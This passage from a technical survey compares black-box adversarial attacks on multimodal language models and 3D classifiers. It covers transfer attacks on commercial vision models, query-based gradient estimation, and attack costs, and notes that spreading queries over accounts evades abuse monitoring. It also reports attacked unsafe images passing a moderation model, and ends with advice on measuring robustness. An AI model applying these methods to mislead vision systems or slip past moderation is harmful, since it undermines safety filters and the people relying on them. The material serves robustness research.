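To score an attack, Nie and colleagues have the victim model describe the altered picture and the target picture. An LLM judge rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating above 0.5 counts as a success. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on 1,000 pairs of pictures, with each pixel value changed by at most 16/255.

| Victim | AnyAttack | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | O-Attack |
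|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 2.3 | 29.1 | 35.0 | 46.5 | 43.5 | 77.2 |
| Claude 4.6 | 1.4 | 42.8 | 50.2 | 76.4 | 76.7 | 81.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 1.7 | 38.2 | 48.3 | 66.7 | 77.6 | 80.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.5 | 37.6 | 50.1 | 79.6 | 66.3 | 85.7 |
| Average of ten | 2.1 | 36.2 | 44.0 | 65.5 | 64.6 | 77.1 |

AnyAttack, which trains a network to generate the perturbations, succeeded only 2.1% of the time with the same budget and the same judge, so neither a lenient judge nor the mere presence of noise can explain the other results.

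Nie and colleagues call all ten models "frontier commercial", but they also list four of them (Qwen 3.5, Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.6V and MiMo V2.5) as open-weight. The four models in the table matter most for closed services. Of these, "Gemini 3.1" is a preview of the Flash-Lite version and "Claude 4.6" is Sonnet, so the rates may not apply to the largest model in each family. The Grok version is also inconsistent, appearing as Grok 4.1 Fast in the list of model identifiers and Grok 4.3 in the results table.

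O-Attack's lead also varies by model. It beats the best earlier attack by 30.7 points on GPT 5.4 but by only 4.9 on Claude and 3.3 on Gemini, where attacks from earlier in 2026 were already nearly as effective.

Among 14 other models, Seed 2.0 from ByteDance resisted the attacks best. O-Attack succeeded against it 49.2% of the time, and no other attack succeeded more than 23.4% of the time. Some of its answers described the tampering but still reported the target's content. One described an altered picture as distorted and glitched but named the target's boats, and another described a surreal edited image but named the target's sheep.

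When Nie and colleagues amplified O-Attack's perturbations, they found contours resembling objects in the target picture. If the image contains a faint outline of a sheep, a model that mentions a sheep is partly right. They measure visibility by the size of the pixel changes, which doesn't establish whether a person would see the outline.

An attack can also count as a success when the source is still visible in the model's answer. In one example, the source showed a motorboat and the target showed a group of sheep in a field. Claude described three sheep looking out of a red truck with a Yamaha boat on top. The boat came from the source, but the answer can still pass a test based mainly on whether the subject is the same, because the sheep came from the target.

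In a second test, which did not use the judge, Nie and colleagues asked six of the models questions about the original pictures and compared their answers with reference answers. Average accuracy fell from 60.7% on clean pictures to 29.3% under M-Attack and 16.1% under O-Attack. The perturbations were not built for particular questions, so the attacks do more than change how a model begins a caption. Testing pictures with random noise of the same size would have shown how much of the drop came from noise alone.

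### From over 90% to 29%

Li and colleagues reported in 2025 that M-Attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. In Nie and colleagues' tests, it succeeded 29.1% of the time on GPT 5.4. Much of this gap comes from how success was scored, so the figures don't show that OpenAI's models became three times as robust.

The original claim rests on 100 pictures and a similarity threshold of 0.3. The judge's instructions describe scores from 0.3 to 0.5 as the same general theme but not highly similar, so many near misses counted as successes. In an appendix, Li and colleagues repeat the test on GPT-4o with 1,000 pictures and several thresholds, which makes it possible to split the drop into parts:

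| Victim | Pictures | Threshold | M-Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 0.3 | 95 |
| GPT-4o | 1,000 | 0.3 | 86.8 |
| GPT-4o | 1,000 | 0.5 | 61.4 |
| GPT 5.4 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 29.1 |

The larger sample accounts for 8 points of the drop and the stricter threshold for 25. The newer model accounts for at most the remaining 32 points, some of which could come from different target pictures or a different judge.

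The same comparison gives the opposite result for Claude. M-Attack succeeded 5.5% of the time on Claude 3.5 at a threshold of 0.5, but 42.8% on Claude 4.6. Gemini changed little, from 44.4% on version 2.0 to 38.2% on version 3.1. An old attack can be more effective on a newer model, perhaps because the newer encoder captures fine detail better or has more in common with CLIP. The companies don't publish enough about their encoders for anyone to check either explanation.

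Even a threshold of 0.5 is fairly loose. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports success rates at 0.9, where the two descriptions must mean nearly the same thing. At that threshold, its FRA-Attack succeeds on 3.8% of pictures for GPT-5.4 and 12.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 0.3% and 3.1% for M-Attack. Attackers can often make a commercial model name the wrong main subject but can seldom make it describe the target scene in detail.

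### Newer models

In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tested attacks on newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google than those in Nie and colleagues' main tests. Their new attack, IAU-FOA, pairs clusters less strictly than FOA-Attack, so that a part of the picture with no good match in the target has less influence. It also varies the picture's exposure and colour balance during the search. The table compares it with MPCAttack on 1,000 pairs of pictures per model, counting a similarity of at least 0.5 as a success.

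| Victim | MPCAttack (%) | IAU-FOA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.0 | 67.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.3 | 69.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5 | 61.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0 | 55.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.4 | 82.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.3 | 77.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3 | 81.2 |

The GPT-5.6 models resisted both attacks better than GPT-5.5 did. Claude Opus 5 was a little harder to mislead than Opus 4.8, while Gemini 3.7 Flash was slightly easier to mislead than its predecessor. All of the newer models are still far from robust to these attacks.

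The August results also show how well IAU-FOA transfers to models that played no part in choosing its settings. Jia and colleagues chose some of those settings by comparing results on six commercial models, so those models' answers influenced the attack, although no individual image was adjusted to them. The GPT-5.6 models, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash were not among the six. IAU-FOA averaged 75.0% on the six models and 66.7% on the five newer ones, so most of its effect carried over.

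O-Attack's results are hard to compare with those of Jia and colleagues, who did not test it. Both groups ran M-Attack, FOA-Attack, M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Jia and colleagues' success rates were lower in all twelve cases, by 0.3 to 16.1 points, although they gave every attack five surrogates. The random choice of target pictures, the wording of the prompt and updates to the models could all have contributed. On GPT-5.4, O-Attack's 77.2% is 10 points above IAU-FOA's 67.2%, but the two groups' rates for the four shared attacks also differed by 4.5 to 8.2 points on that model. The groups agreed much more closely on the ranking of the older attacks than on their success rates.

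The choice of images alone can greatly affect the results. In tests by Jia and colleagues, IAU-FOA, MPCAttack and M-Attack-V2 each averaged about 10 points higher across the six main models on a set of 100 image pairs than on the full 1,000. Because the difference was nearly the same for all three attacks, the smaller set most likely happened to contain easier pairs.

M-Attack-V2 had reported success rates of 60 to 61% on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, and GPT-6.1 Sol, the hardest of its six commercial targets. The main tests used 100 pairs and followed M-Attack's protocol. If the success threshold was still 0.3, the rate at 0.5 would probably be well below 60%. The result does show that targeted perturbations built on open encoders still affect the current flagship.

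*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) similarly reports that Claude remained vulnerable from one version to the next. Its attack, which also matches features at intermediate layers, succeeded on 69.2% of images against Claude 4.6 and 76.5% against Claude 4.7.

### The cost of a smaller change

A budget of 16/255 lets each colour value in the image shift by up to about 6% of its full range. O-Attack's success rate falls quickly as the budget shrinks, and how quickly depends on the victim model.

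| Budget | GPT 5.4 | Claude 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 | Grok | Kimi K2.5 | Six-model average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 52.0 | 40.0 | 53.0 | 57.0 | 25.0 | 47.7 |
| 12/255 | 64.0 | 63.0 | 67.0 | 72.0 | 67.0 | 67.3 |
| 16/255 | 77.2 | 81.6 | 80.9 | 85.7 | 79.7 | 81.4 |

GPT 5.4 appears to be the most robust of these five models at the largest perturbation budget, but at the smallest it is easier to mislead than Claude or Kimi. A robustness ranking of commercial models can therefore reverse when only the budget changes. The rates for the two smaller budgets are whole percentages, so they probably come from about 100 pictures. That makes the exact order uncertain, but Kimi's drop from 79.7% to 25.0% is far too large to be sampling error.

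With perturbations limited to 4/255, M-Attack-V2 and the attacks it was compared with remained weak on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The high success rates depend on changes large enough to give the picture a faint texture.

### Does more reasoning help?

Many commercial models can reason in text before they answer. This reasoning might reveal that a model's reading of an image is implausible, such as a sheep on a motorboat, or it might start from the misreading and elaborate on it.

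Nie and colleagues tried five levels of reasoning effort on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and found no consistent reduction in success rate or similarity. On GPT-5.5, O-Attack succeeded 64% of the time with no reasoning and 70% with high effort, which they take as a sign that reasoning can strengthen the attack. They probably used 100 pictures, since the rates are round numbers, in which case each rate has a margin of error of about 9 points and the rise could easily be chance.

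Two other groups compared standard and reasoning versions of the same models.

| Attack | Threshold | Model | Standard (%) | With reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 0.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 | 35 |
| M-Attack | 0.3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78 | 81 |
| FRA-Attack | 0.9 | GPT-5.4 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| FRA-Attack | 0.9 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.1 | 15.0 |
| FRA-Attack | 0.9 | Gemini 3 Flash | 4.0 | 4.6 |
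| O-Attack | 0.5 | GPT-5.5 | 64 | 70 |

Reasoning lowered the rate twice and raised it four times, mostly by amounts that mean little. FRA-Attack's average similarity scores, which don't depend on a threshold, changed by at most 0.005 on each of its three models. The tests give no reason to expect reasoning to protect models, and only weak evidence that it makes them more vulnerable.

Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning takes place only in text, while both versions of a model share the same vision components. If the encoder represents the picture as a flock of sheep, the later text contains little information that could correct the mistake. This explanation fits the results, but nobody in these studies examined the models' internal features to confirm it.

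### From photographs to pictures of 3D objects

All these attacks perturb a finished image. This matches one realistic 3D case, in which the attacker supplies the renders, for example by uploading product views to a shop, and so controls every pixel. The attacker could perturb each view separately, aiming all the perturbations at the same wrong object. O-Attack takes about four minutes per image on one consumer graphics card, so twenty views would take about 80 minutes.

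It is less clear how well the attack would work on such views. The source photographs have plenty of textured detail to hide a pattern in, while a grey chair on a white background has almost none. The same change might be more obvious there, both to a person and to a model that comments on visual glitches. In Nie and colleagues' captioning tests, the victim model also described only one altered picture at a time, so the results don't show what happens when a request contains several views.

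Placing the perturbation on the object before rendering is harder still, because the attacker can change only the pixels that the object covers. If a chair fills 30% of the picture, the attacker can't alter the other 70%. The same texture also has to work from every angle and under any lighting. M-Attack's random crops may help with the limited area, since they already force separate parts of a picture to carry the target's content. Guo and colleagues showed with road patches that a perturbation confined to part of a picture can affect closed models, but they used software to paste the patches into finished photographs.

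## What can an attacker do with answers alone?

An attacker whose transferred input fails can still learn from the victim's replies and try again. How much each reply helps depends on what it contains. A service may return a score for each label, such as 0.62 for "chair" and 0.21 for "vase", or only the top label, or free text. If a small change to the input lowers the "chair" score to 0.61, an attacker who sees scores knows that the change helped, but one who sees only labels gets "chair" both times and can't tell.

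### Estimating a gradient from scores

To find out how a score $s$ responds to one coordinate, the attacker moves that coordinate a small distance $h$ each way and compares the two scores:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{s(x+he_i)-s(x-he_i)}{2h},$$

where $e_i$ is a change to coordinate $i$ alone. This estimate, called a central difference, takes two queries per coordinate. A cloud of 1,024 points has 3,072 coordinates, so one gradient takes 6,144 queries and an attack of 100 steps takes 614,400. Six pose parameters take only 12 queries per gradient.

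A cheaper method is to move all the coordinates at once in $B$ random directions $u_i$, and average the directions according to how much each one changes the score:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\frac{s(x+hu_i)-s(x-hu_i)}{2h}\,u_i.$$

With $n$ coordinates, the cosine between this estimate and the true gradient is roughly $\sqrt{B/(n+B)}$. For 3,072 coordinates, $B = 50$ directions take 100 queries and give a cosine of about 0.13. A step along the estimate lowers the score about an eighth as much as a step along the true gradient, but takes about a sixtieth of the queries. Most of the step distorts the object without lowering the score, although these distortions partly cancel over many steps.

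The attacker can also search fewer parameters, for example by allowing only smooth changes or by varying the pose. *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space* (2017) reports that changes to lighting, material and surface direction can mislead both classifiers and models that answer questions about pictures, even with a renderer that provides no gradient. AdvDreamer searched six pose parameters, but it queried the surrogate, not GPT-4o. Searching fewer parameters also misses some weaknesses. For example, turning a chair won't reveal that a model misreads it only when its legs are bent.

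### Following the boundary between two labels

An attacker who sees only labels has to work at the decision boundary, where a tiny change can switch the victim model's answer. *3DHacker* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes how to do this with point clouds. The attacker starts with a cloud that the victim already misclassifies and searches between it and the clean original, such as a chair, halving the remaining interval after each reply. Ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the starting distance.

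Tao and colleagues make the starting cloud by mixing the smooth and jagged patterns of a chair cloud and a vase cloud, using the same kind of decomposition as AOF. Averaging the two clouds directly would scramble the surface, because the points have no fixed order. Tao and colleagues begin with 85% of the chair's smooth part and 20% of its fine detail, then reduce the chair's share until the victim gives a wrong answer.

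At the boundary cloud $P_b$, the attacker tries random shifts $v_i$ and computes

$$\nabla S = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\varphi(P_b+v_i)\,v_i,$$

where $\varphi$ is 1 if the victim's answer is wrong and −1 if it is right. The result points roughly towards the wrong answers. The attacker takes a step that way, then moves back towards the chair until the label is about to change again. Repeating this can bring the misread cloud closer and closer to the original.

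Labels give a somewhat less accurate estimate of the gradient's direction than scores do. If the boundary is nearly flat, an estimate from 50 labels over 3,072 coordinates has a cosine of about 0.10 with the true gradient, compared with 0.13 for scores along 50 directions. The number of coordinates matters much more, since 50 labels give a cosine of about 0.92 when the attacker varies only six pose parameters.

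Tao and colleagues use 50 shifts per round for 200 rounds, which takes 10,000 queries, not counting those needed to return to the boundary. Using 10 shifts per round would cut this to 2,000, but in their test on PointNet it raised the distortion (the square root of the summed squared shifts) from 0.86 to 1.37. Using 70 shifts brought no improvement over 50.

*Hard-Label Black-Box Attacks on 3D Point Clouds*, a follow-up by Liu, Tao and colleagues (2024), reports averages of 2,405 queries on PointNet, 2,660 on DGCNN and 2,800 on PointNet++. On PointNet, the attack succeeded 82.4% of the time with 500 queries, 94.2% with 1,000 and 100% with 2,000. Doubling the budget to 4,000 reduced distortion, measured by Hausdorff distance, from 0.0148 to 0.0105. Distortion is a better measure than success rate of what the extra queries achieve, because the attack starts from a point cloud that the model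 already misclassifies.

These query counts are hard to reconcile with the paper's settings, which specify $30\sqrt{t}$ queries for the direction estimate in round $t$, or about 20,000 over 100 rounds. The reported total for PointNet averages about 23 queries per round, fewer than the 30 that even the first round should need. Liu and colleagues cite rate limits at commercial 3D services as a reason to save queries, but they test only research classifiers.

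### Combining transfer with queries

A transferred input can give a query attack a head start. In the earlier linear example, the clean chair scored 0.5 on the victim model, and an input transferred from a surrogate with a cosine of 0.3 lowered the score to 0.2. An attacker who continues with queries only has to remove the remaining 0.2.

The surrogate's gradient can also save queries. For an input with 3,072 coordinates, an attacker would need about 300 random directions, or 600 queries, to estimate the victim's gradient with a cosine similarity of 0.3. The surrogate provides an equally good direction without querying the victim. However, its errors tend to repeat at every step, so they don't partly cancel as the errors from new random directions do.

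In a label-only attack, the attacker can start from a transferred input that already misleads the victim, instead of the mixed cloud, and use queries to reduce its distortion. If the transferred input fails, the attacker must first strengthen it until the label changes.

*Shape-invariant 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) uses a surrogate model, DGCNN, to decide which points to move first, ranking them by how much its answer changes when each one slides along the surface. The attacker then moves one point at a time, trying both directions, and keeps a move if it lowers the victim's score for the right label. The table compares the attack's average number of queries with that of SimBA, which chooses its directions at random.

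| Victim | SimBA | Attack guided by DGCNN |
|---|---|---|
| PAConv | 73.2 | 53.9 |
| CurveNet | 114.5 | 81.5 |
| PointNet++ | 683.8 | 417.0 |

The guided attack needs 26 to 39% fewer queries, with success rates of 95.8 to 100%. Part of this reduction could come from keeping the points on the surface, but the ranking seems to help too. In a separate test on PAConv, moving points in the surrogate's order did more damage than moving them in random order. Both attacks need few queries because each step is large (0.32 for clouds scaled to a unit cube).

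Researchers should report results like these separately from pure transfer. Suppose 30 of 100 transferred clouds mislead the victim on the first try and another 60 after up to 2,000 queries each. Reporting a transfer rate of 90% would greatly exaggerate how many weaknesses the two models share, because the attacker used the victim's replies to fix the other 60. Researchers should also report separately any success that came from sending many transferred versions and keeping the one that works.

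### An object that misleads a scene model

In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Liu and Hu (2025) attacked seven open models. Each model takes a point cloud of a room and a description, such as "the red chair in the middle", and returns a box around the matching object. These models are closer to 3D VLMs than classifiers are, although they return a box instead of text.

The attacker places a small object, such as a bag, on a surface near the described object, then adjusts the bag's points until the model draws its box around the bag. A trial counts as successful if the overlap between the model's box and the bag's own box is more than 60% of their combined volume. The search uses about 200 scenes to find one version of the bag that works in all of them, so the attacker can place it in new scenes without further queries.

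EDA, the most accurate of the seven models in the main test, found 85.76% of objects that were the only one of their kind in the room before the attack and 20.61% after it. Liu and Hu didn't test an inserted object without optimisation, so some of the drop could come from the object's presence alone. The supplement to *Seeing is Not Believing* gives some evidence that the optimisation matters. When Liu and Hu adapted three older label-only image attacks to the same task, EDA still found 38 to 45% of these objects. The attack also worked when the adversarial object was far from the one described, so it doesn't depend on covering its target.

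The number of queries is unclear. The search tries 100 random changes per round for 50 rounds. That would take 5,000 queries if each change were tested in one scene, but a million if each were tested in all 200 scenes.

### Turning text into a score

When a chat model replies in free text, the attacker needs a score to guide the search. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP's text encoder to measure how similar an answer is to the target text. A random change counts as helpful if it raises that similarity.

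Their attack, HardPatch, divides a picture into 49 patches and blanks each one in turn to find which affects the answer most. It then replaces up to four patches with noise and uses the model's answers to adjust the noise. On ImageNet photographs, the answers reached an average similarity of 0.759 for GPT-4V and 0.772 for Claude 3.5. Both are below the 0.8 that Ai and colleagues require for a successful targeted attack. The paper gives no success rates for these models.

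The main target answer was "Unknown", which a model might reasonably give when part of a picture is obscured. Blanking patches was not enough to produce this answer on three open models, where the similarity was only 0.46 to 0.48, compared with 0.84 to 0.87 for the full attack. Unoptimised noise would have been a closer control.

Ai and colleagues report that the attack typically needs 100 to 300 queries. With their settings, however, the attack tries 200 random changes per step for up to 100 steps, or as many as 20,000 queries per patch. The reported count would cover only the initial ranking and roughly one step, so it is weak evidence that the attack is cheap to run on a commercial service.

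An attacker could avoid some of the problems with free text by asking the model to choose between "chair" and "vase". That would turn the reply into a label, but an image that fools the model on this question might not fool it when a user asks for a description.

### Random answers, limits and price

A model may give different answers to the same input, especially near a decision boundary. If each label has an independent 30% chance of being flipped, the attacker needs about six times as many random directions to estimate the gradient with the same accuracy. A single wrong label can also make a binary search for the boundary continue in the wrong half of the interval. If the model returns scores, the attacker can use larger shifts to produce changes that exceed the noise, but the estimate then describes the gradient at the current point less accurately.

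Huang and colleagues made the closest measurement on 3D data when they tested their attack on classifiers that randomly drop some of the input points. The table gives the average number of queries, with the success rate in brackets.

| Victim | No points dropped | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAConv | 53.9 (100.0%) | 651.6 (75.4%) | 466.1 (84.4%) |
| SimpleView | 101.6 (100.0%) | 1,090.6 (51.1%) | 850.0 (63.7%) |
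| PointNet | 29.9 (99.9%) | 150.9 (96.9%) | 260.1 (93.6%) |

Dropping 30% of the points raised the average number of queries for PAConv twelvefold. Failed attempts may account for much of this increase, because each one can use two queries for every point in the cloud. Some successes may also be due to chance, since the published algorithm stops at the first wrong answer. If a service's answers vary, an attacker would have to send the finished input several times to check that it works reliably.

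Price and rate limits are a bigger problem for methods that need more queries. At an assumed one cent per query and a limit of one query per second, 2,405 queries would cost about $24 and take 40 minutes. The 614,400 queries needed for 100 full gradients on a single object would cost $6,144 and take a week. A provider that monitors for abuse might also block the account before the search finishes, although spreading the queries over several accounts would make them harder to link.

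None of these query studies tested a commercial model on 3D input, whether point clouds or renders of a 3D object. Starting with a pose search would take the fewest queries. If each round used 50 labels to estimate a direction and ten more queries to return to the boundary, 20 rounds would take 1,200 queries, or 20 minutes at the same assumed rate.

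## How should black-box robustness be measured?

Nie et al. and Jia et al. ran the same attack on GPT-5.4 but reported different success rates. A success rate depends on the attack, the victim model, how the researchers set up the test, and what they counted as a success.

### What to keep the same

A larger or better set of surrogates can make a weak attack look strong. In Nie and colleagues' main comparison, O-Attack used three surrogates, M-Attack-V2 used four and MPCAttack used at least five, so O-Attack's lead did not come from having more surrogates. When O-Attack and M-Attack-V2 used four surrogates each, O-Attack averaged 82.2% and M-Attack-V2 averaged 69.2%.

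The victim model's exact version matters too. The supplement to *Omni-Attack*, which presents another attack on commercial models, lists dated versions such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Nie and colleagues list undated names such as "openai/gpt-5.4", which they reached through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models. They warn that provider updates can change the answers, and that repeating the test would require the original picture pairs, settings and raw responses. Keeping the raw responses also lets other researchers rescore them under a different rule.

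Changing the question can change an attack's measured success rate even when the attacked input stays the same. *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes attacks on the main object in each picture. The strongest attack on the open model LLaVA cut its image encoder's accuracy from 89.21% to 0.15%. LLaVA still answered 44.60% of questions about the pictures correctly, down from 78.43%, partly because some questions were not about the attacked object. Asking "What is this object?" therefore tends to produce a higher attack success rate than asking about the floor behind it.

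Services may preprocess the same input differently, so testers should save the exact file they send and record any scaling, resampling or resizing they know about.

Evaluations of black-box robustness should count every query to the victim model, including those made before the optimisation starts. When *Omni-Attack* targets a model's reading of text, it first removes each piece of text from the picture, one at a time, and puts the same question to a model each time to find the piece that matters. If that model is the victim, these count as queries, even though the rest of the attack runs on surrogates. This step is important because optimising the whole picture instead of the relevant region lowered the success rate on GPT-4o from 38.5% to 1.5%.

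It is difficult to choose a single distortion level for comparing attacks, because which attack does better can depend on the level. Liu and Cheung plotted success rate against distortion and found that their untargeted vision attack overtook the caption attack only above a certain distortion level. A plot like this is more informative than a success rate at one level.

### The surrogate-by-victim table

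The main result of a transfer study should be a table with a row for each surrogate and a column for each victim. The diagonal cells, where the surrogate and the victim are the same model, give white-box results and don't belong in an average transfer rate.

An average success rate can overstate how well an attack transfers if it includes the source model, the one the attack was built on. In Tang and colleagues' results for 3D-Adv, point clouds built on PointNet misled PointNet 100% of the time and three other classifiers 1.4%, 4.9% and 1.3% of the time. The average is 26.9% across all four models but 2.5% across the other three. Ranking attacks by their success on the source model can also be misleading. PF-Attack succeeded less often than 3D-Adv on PointNet, at 94.0%, but averaged 28.8% on the other three.

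Some off-diagonal cells are also easier than they look because the surrogate and victim are closely related. In *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026), MPCAttack succeeded about 90% of the time on InternVL3-8B and about 32% on Qwen2.5-VL. One of its surrogates was InternVL3-1B, a smaller model from the same family as InternVL3-8B.

MPCAttack's use of an InternVL surrogate may not explain its success on InternVL models. O-Attack has no InternVL surrogate and still succeeded 90.4% of the time on InternVL 3.5, so these models may be easy to mislead. Researchers could test this by rerunning MPCAttack without that surrogate. For 3D models, a transfer between PointLLM and GPT4Point would also need to be labeled as a transfer between related models, because both use Point-BERT.

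### Counting only the answers that changed

Suppose a victim model names 80 of 100 clean objects correctly. Under attack, it still names 50 of those 80 correctly, and it still gets the 20 it misnamed before wrong. Its error rate under attack is 50%, but the attack's conditional success rate, which counts only the objects the model first named correctly, is 30 out of 80, or 37.5%.

Even the conditional rate includes any errors that random noise of the same size would have caused. If such noise makes 10 of the 80 answers wrong, or 12.5%, then the optimisation accounts for the remaining 25 percentage points.

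This subtraction is not very informative unless the noise resembles the attack. Moving every point in its own random direction roughens the whole surface, so it is a poor control for an attack that bends the surface smoothly. A better control would bend the same regions by the same amount in random directions.

The tester should also send the clean objects a second time. If a model's answers vary, it may have named some of the 80 correctly by luck, and it would get a few of them wrong on a second try even without an attack.

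The main 3D studies don't all state clearly whether their success rates count errors the model made before the attack. Liu and Cheung's main classification rates are conditional, although their written definition of success would include those errors. Tang and colleagues' rates seem to be conditional too, even on the noisy scans in ScanObjectNN. 3D-Adv's success rate against PointMamba there was only 1.2%, so if errors on unattacked scans counted, PointMamba would have to be at least 98.8% accurate. Ruan and colleagues include a random-pose control but report average accuracy, not the number of individual answers that changed.

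Nie and colleagues use the unconditional count in a test of image moderation, where an attack succeeds if the model classifies an unsafe picture as safe. GPT-5.5 missed 90.9% of the attacked pictures, but it also missed 23.7% of the unaltered ones, so the attack raised the miss rate by 67.2 percentage points.

The choice of convention can change which model looks more robust. The table uses their question-answering results for O-Attack, with accuracy in per cent.

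| Victim | Clean | Attacked | Points lost | Share of clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 69.6 | 21.9 | 47.7 | 69% |
| Claude 4.6 | 45.2 | 7.4 | 37.8 | 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 67.6 | 22.3 | 45.3 | 67% |
| Grok 4.1 | 45.2 | 14.1 | 31.1 | 69% |

Claude lost fewer points than GPT 5.4 or Gemini, but it started from a lower clean accuracy and lost the largest share of it. The last column only approximates the conditional rate, because an attack can turn some wrong answers into right ones. Calculating the exact rate requires the answers to each question before and after the attack.

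One drawback of conditional rates is that they score each victim on a different set of objects, the ones it named correctly. A weak model may name only the easy objects correctly. Researchers can check for this by also comparing the victims on the objects they all named correctly.

A targeted attack needs a different baseline, the rate at which clean inputs already produce the target answer. This rate is close to zero when pictures are paired at random, so the choice of convention matters much less.

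### What the judge counts as success

A partial-credit score under attack is hard to interpret without the score on clean inputs. In Liu and Cheung's captioning test, PointLLM scored only 46.6 out of 100 on clean objects, so a score of 26.4 under attack is a drop of 20.2 points, not 73.6.

Judges for image attacks differ in how they score an answer that describes both the true category and the target category. *Omni-Attack* uses GPT-4.1 to classify each caption as describing the true category, the target category, both or neither, and counts only the target category alone as a success. In one example, the attack is meant to make a model describe a memorial plaque as a freight car. The model describes a freight car with an information panel about a church, which counts as a failure because the panel is still recognizable as the plaque. Earlier attacks scored substantially lower under this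 rule than in their original papers.

Nie and colleagues' judge is more lenient. It is instructed not to lower the score much for extra information that doesn't contradict the other description, so Claude's caption of sheep in a truck with a boat on top could still count as a success.

Keyword matching is a cruder alternative to using a judge. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* reports a keyword matching rate beside the success rate. Keyword matching avoids a judge's inconsistency but can miss a correct answer that is worded differently. For example, one of Nie and colleagues' target pictures shows geese, which several models called ducks. A search for "geese" would reject those answers, though a judge might reasonably accept them.

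Neither Nie and colleagues nor Liu and Cheung report checking their judge against human ratings. Two people could do this with little effort by scoring a few hundred answers without knowing which came from attacked inputs. Studies should report the agreement rate separately for successes and failures, because if 95% of attacks fail, a judge that always answers "failure" agrees with people 95% of the time.

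Small judging errors matter most when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose a judge misses 5% of real successes and wrongly accepts 5% of failures. A true success rate of 80% would be measured as 77%, but a true rate of 5% would be measured as 9.5%, almost double. Many point-cloud transfer rates are low enough for this to be a serious problem if an LLM judge scores the answers.

### Where to draw the line

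A similarity score becomes a success rate only after someone chooses a threshold. In an appendix, Nie and colleagues write the rate for $N$ pictures with scores $s_i$ as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\tau) = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{s_i > \tau\},$$

where the last term is 1 if the score exceeds the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise.

If ten pictures score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the success rate is 70% when a score must exceed 0.3, 50% when it must exceed 0.5 and 0% when it must exceed 0.9. Counting a score of exactly 0.5 as a success, as Jia and colleagues did, raises the 50% to 60%. Judges often give round numbers, so this choice could matter in practice. But it can't explain why Jia and colleagues' rates were lower, because counting scores equal to the threshold can only raise a rate.

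The judge's instructions are also ambiguous at 0.5, which is both the highest score for descriptions that are only related and the lowest for descriptions of the same subject.

Nie and colleagues varied the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 for O-Attack and FOA-Attack on 19 models. Both attacks' success rates fell as the threshold rose. O-Attack had the higher success rate over most of the range, but the gap narrowed at the strictest thresholds, where many of the rates approached zero.

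The average similarity score equals the success rate averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, because a picture with a score of 0.7 counts as a success at every threshold below 0.7, which is 70% of the range. On GPT 5.4, O-Attack leads FOA-Attack by 42.2 points at a threshold of 0.5 but by 26.9 points on average. On Qwen 3.5, it leads M-Attack-V2 by 5.3 points at 0.5 but by only 0.4 on average, so its lead must be much smaller or reversed at most other thresholds.

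### How many objects are enough

If an attack succeeds $k$ times in $n$ independent trials, the observed rate is $p = k/n$, and its 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If an attack succeeds in 52 of 100 trials, the 95% margin of error is 9.8 points, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 62%. With 1,000 trials at the same success rate, the margin is 3.1 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many trials.

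Nie and colleagues probably used about 100 pictures to test O-Attack. At the smallest pixel budget they tried, its success rate was 12 percentage points higher on GPT 5.4 than on Claude. If the two models were tested on different pictures, that gap would have a margin of error of about 14 points, so chance could explain it. The models were probably tested on the same pictures, which allows a more precise comparison, but making it requires the result for each picture.

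The margin-of-error formula is unreliable when no attack succeeds, because it gives a margin of zero. If none of 100 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 3%.

3D tests have an extra trap, since it is easy to render many pictures of one object. Twenty views of each of 50 chairs make 1,000 pictures, but a chair that misleads the model from one angle is more likely to do so from the next. If $m$ is the number of views per object and $\rho$ is the correlation between results for the same object, the pictures carry about as much information as

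$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 pictures are worth about 95. Adding more chairs would help far more than adding more views.

### Answers that vary, change or never arrive

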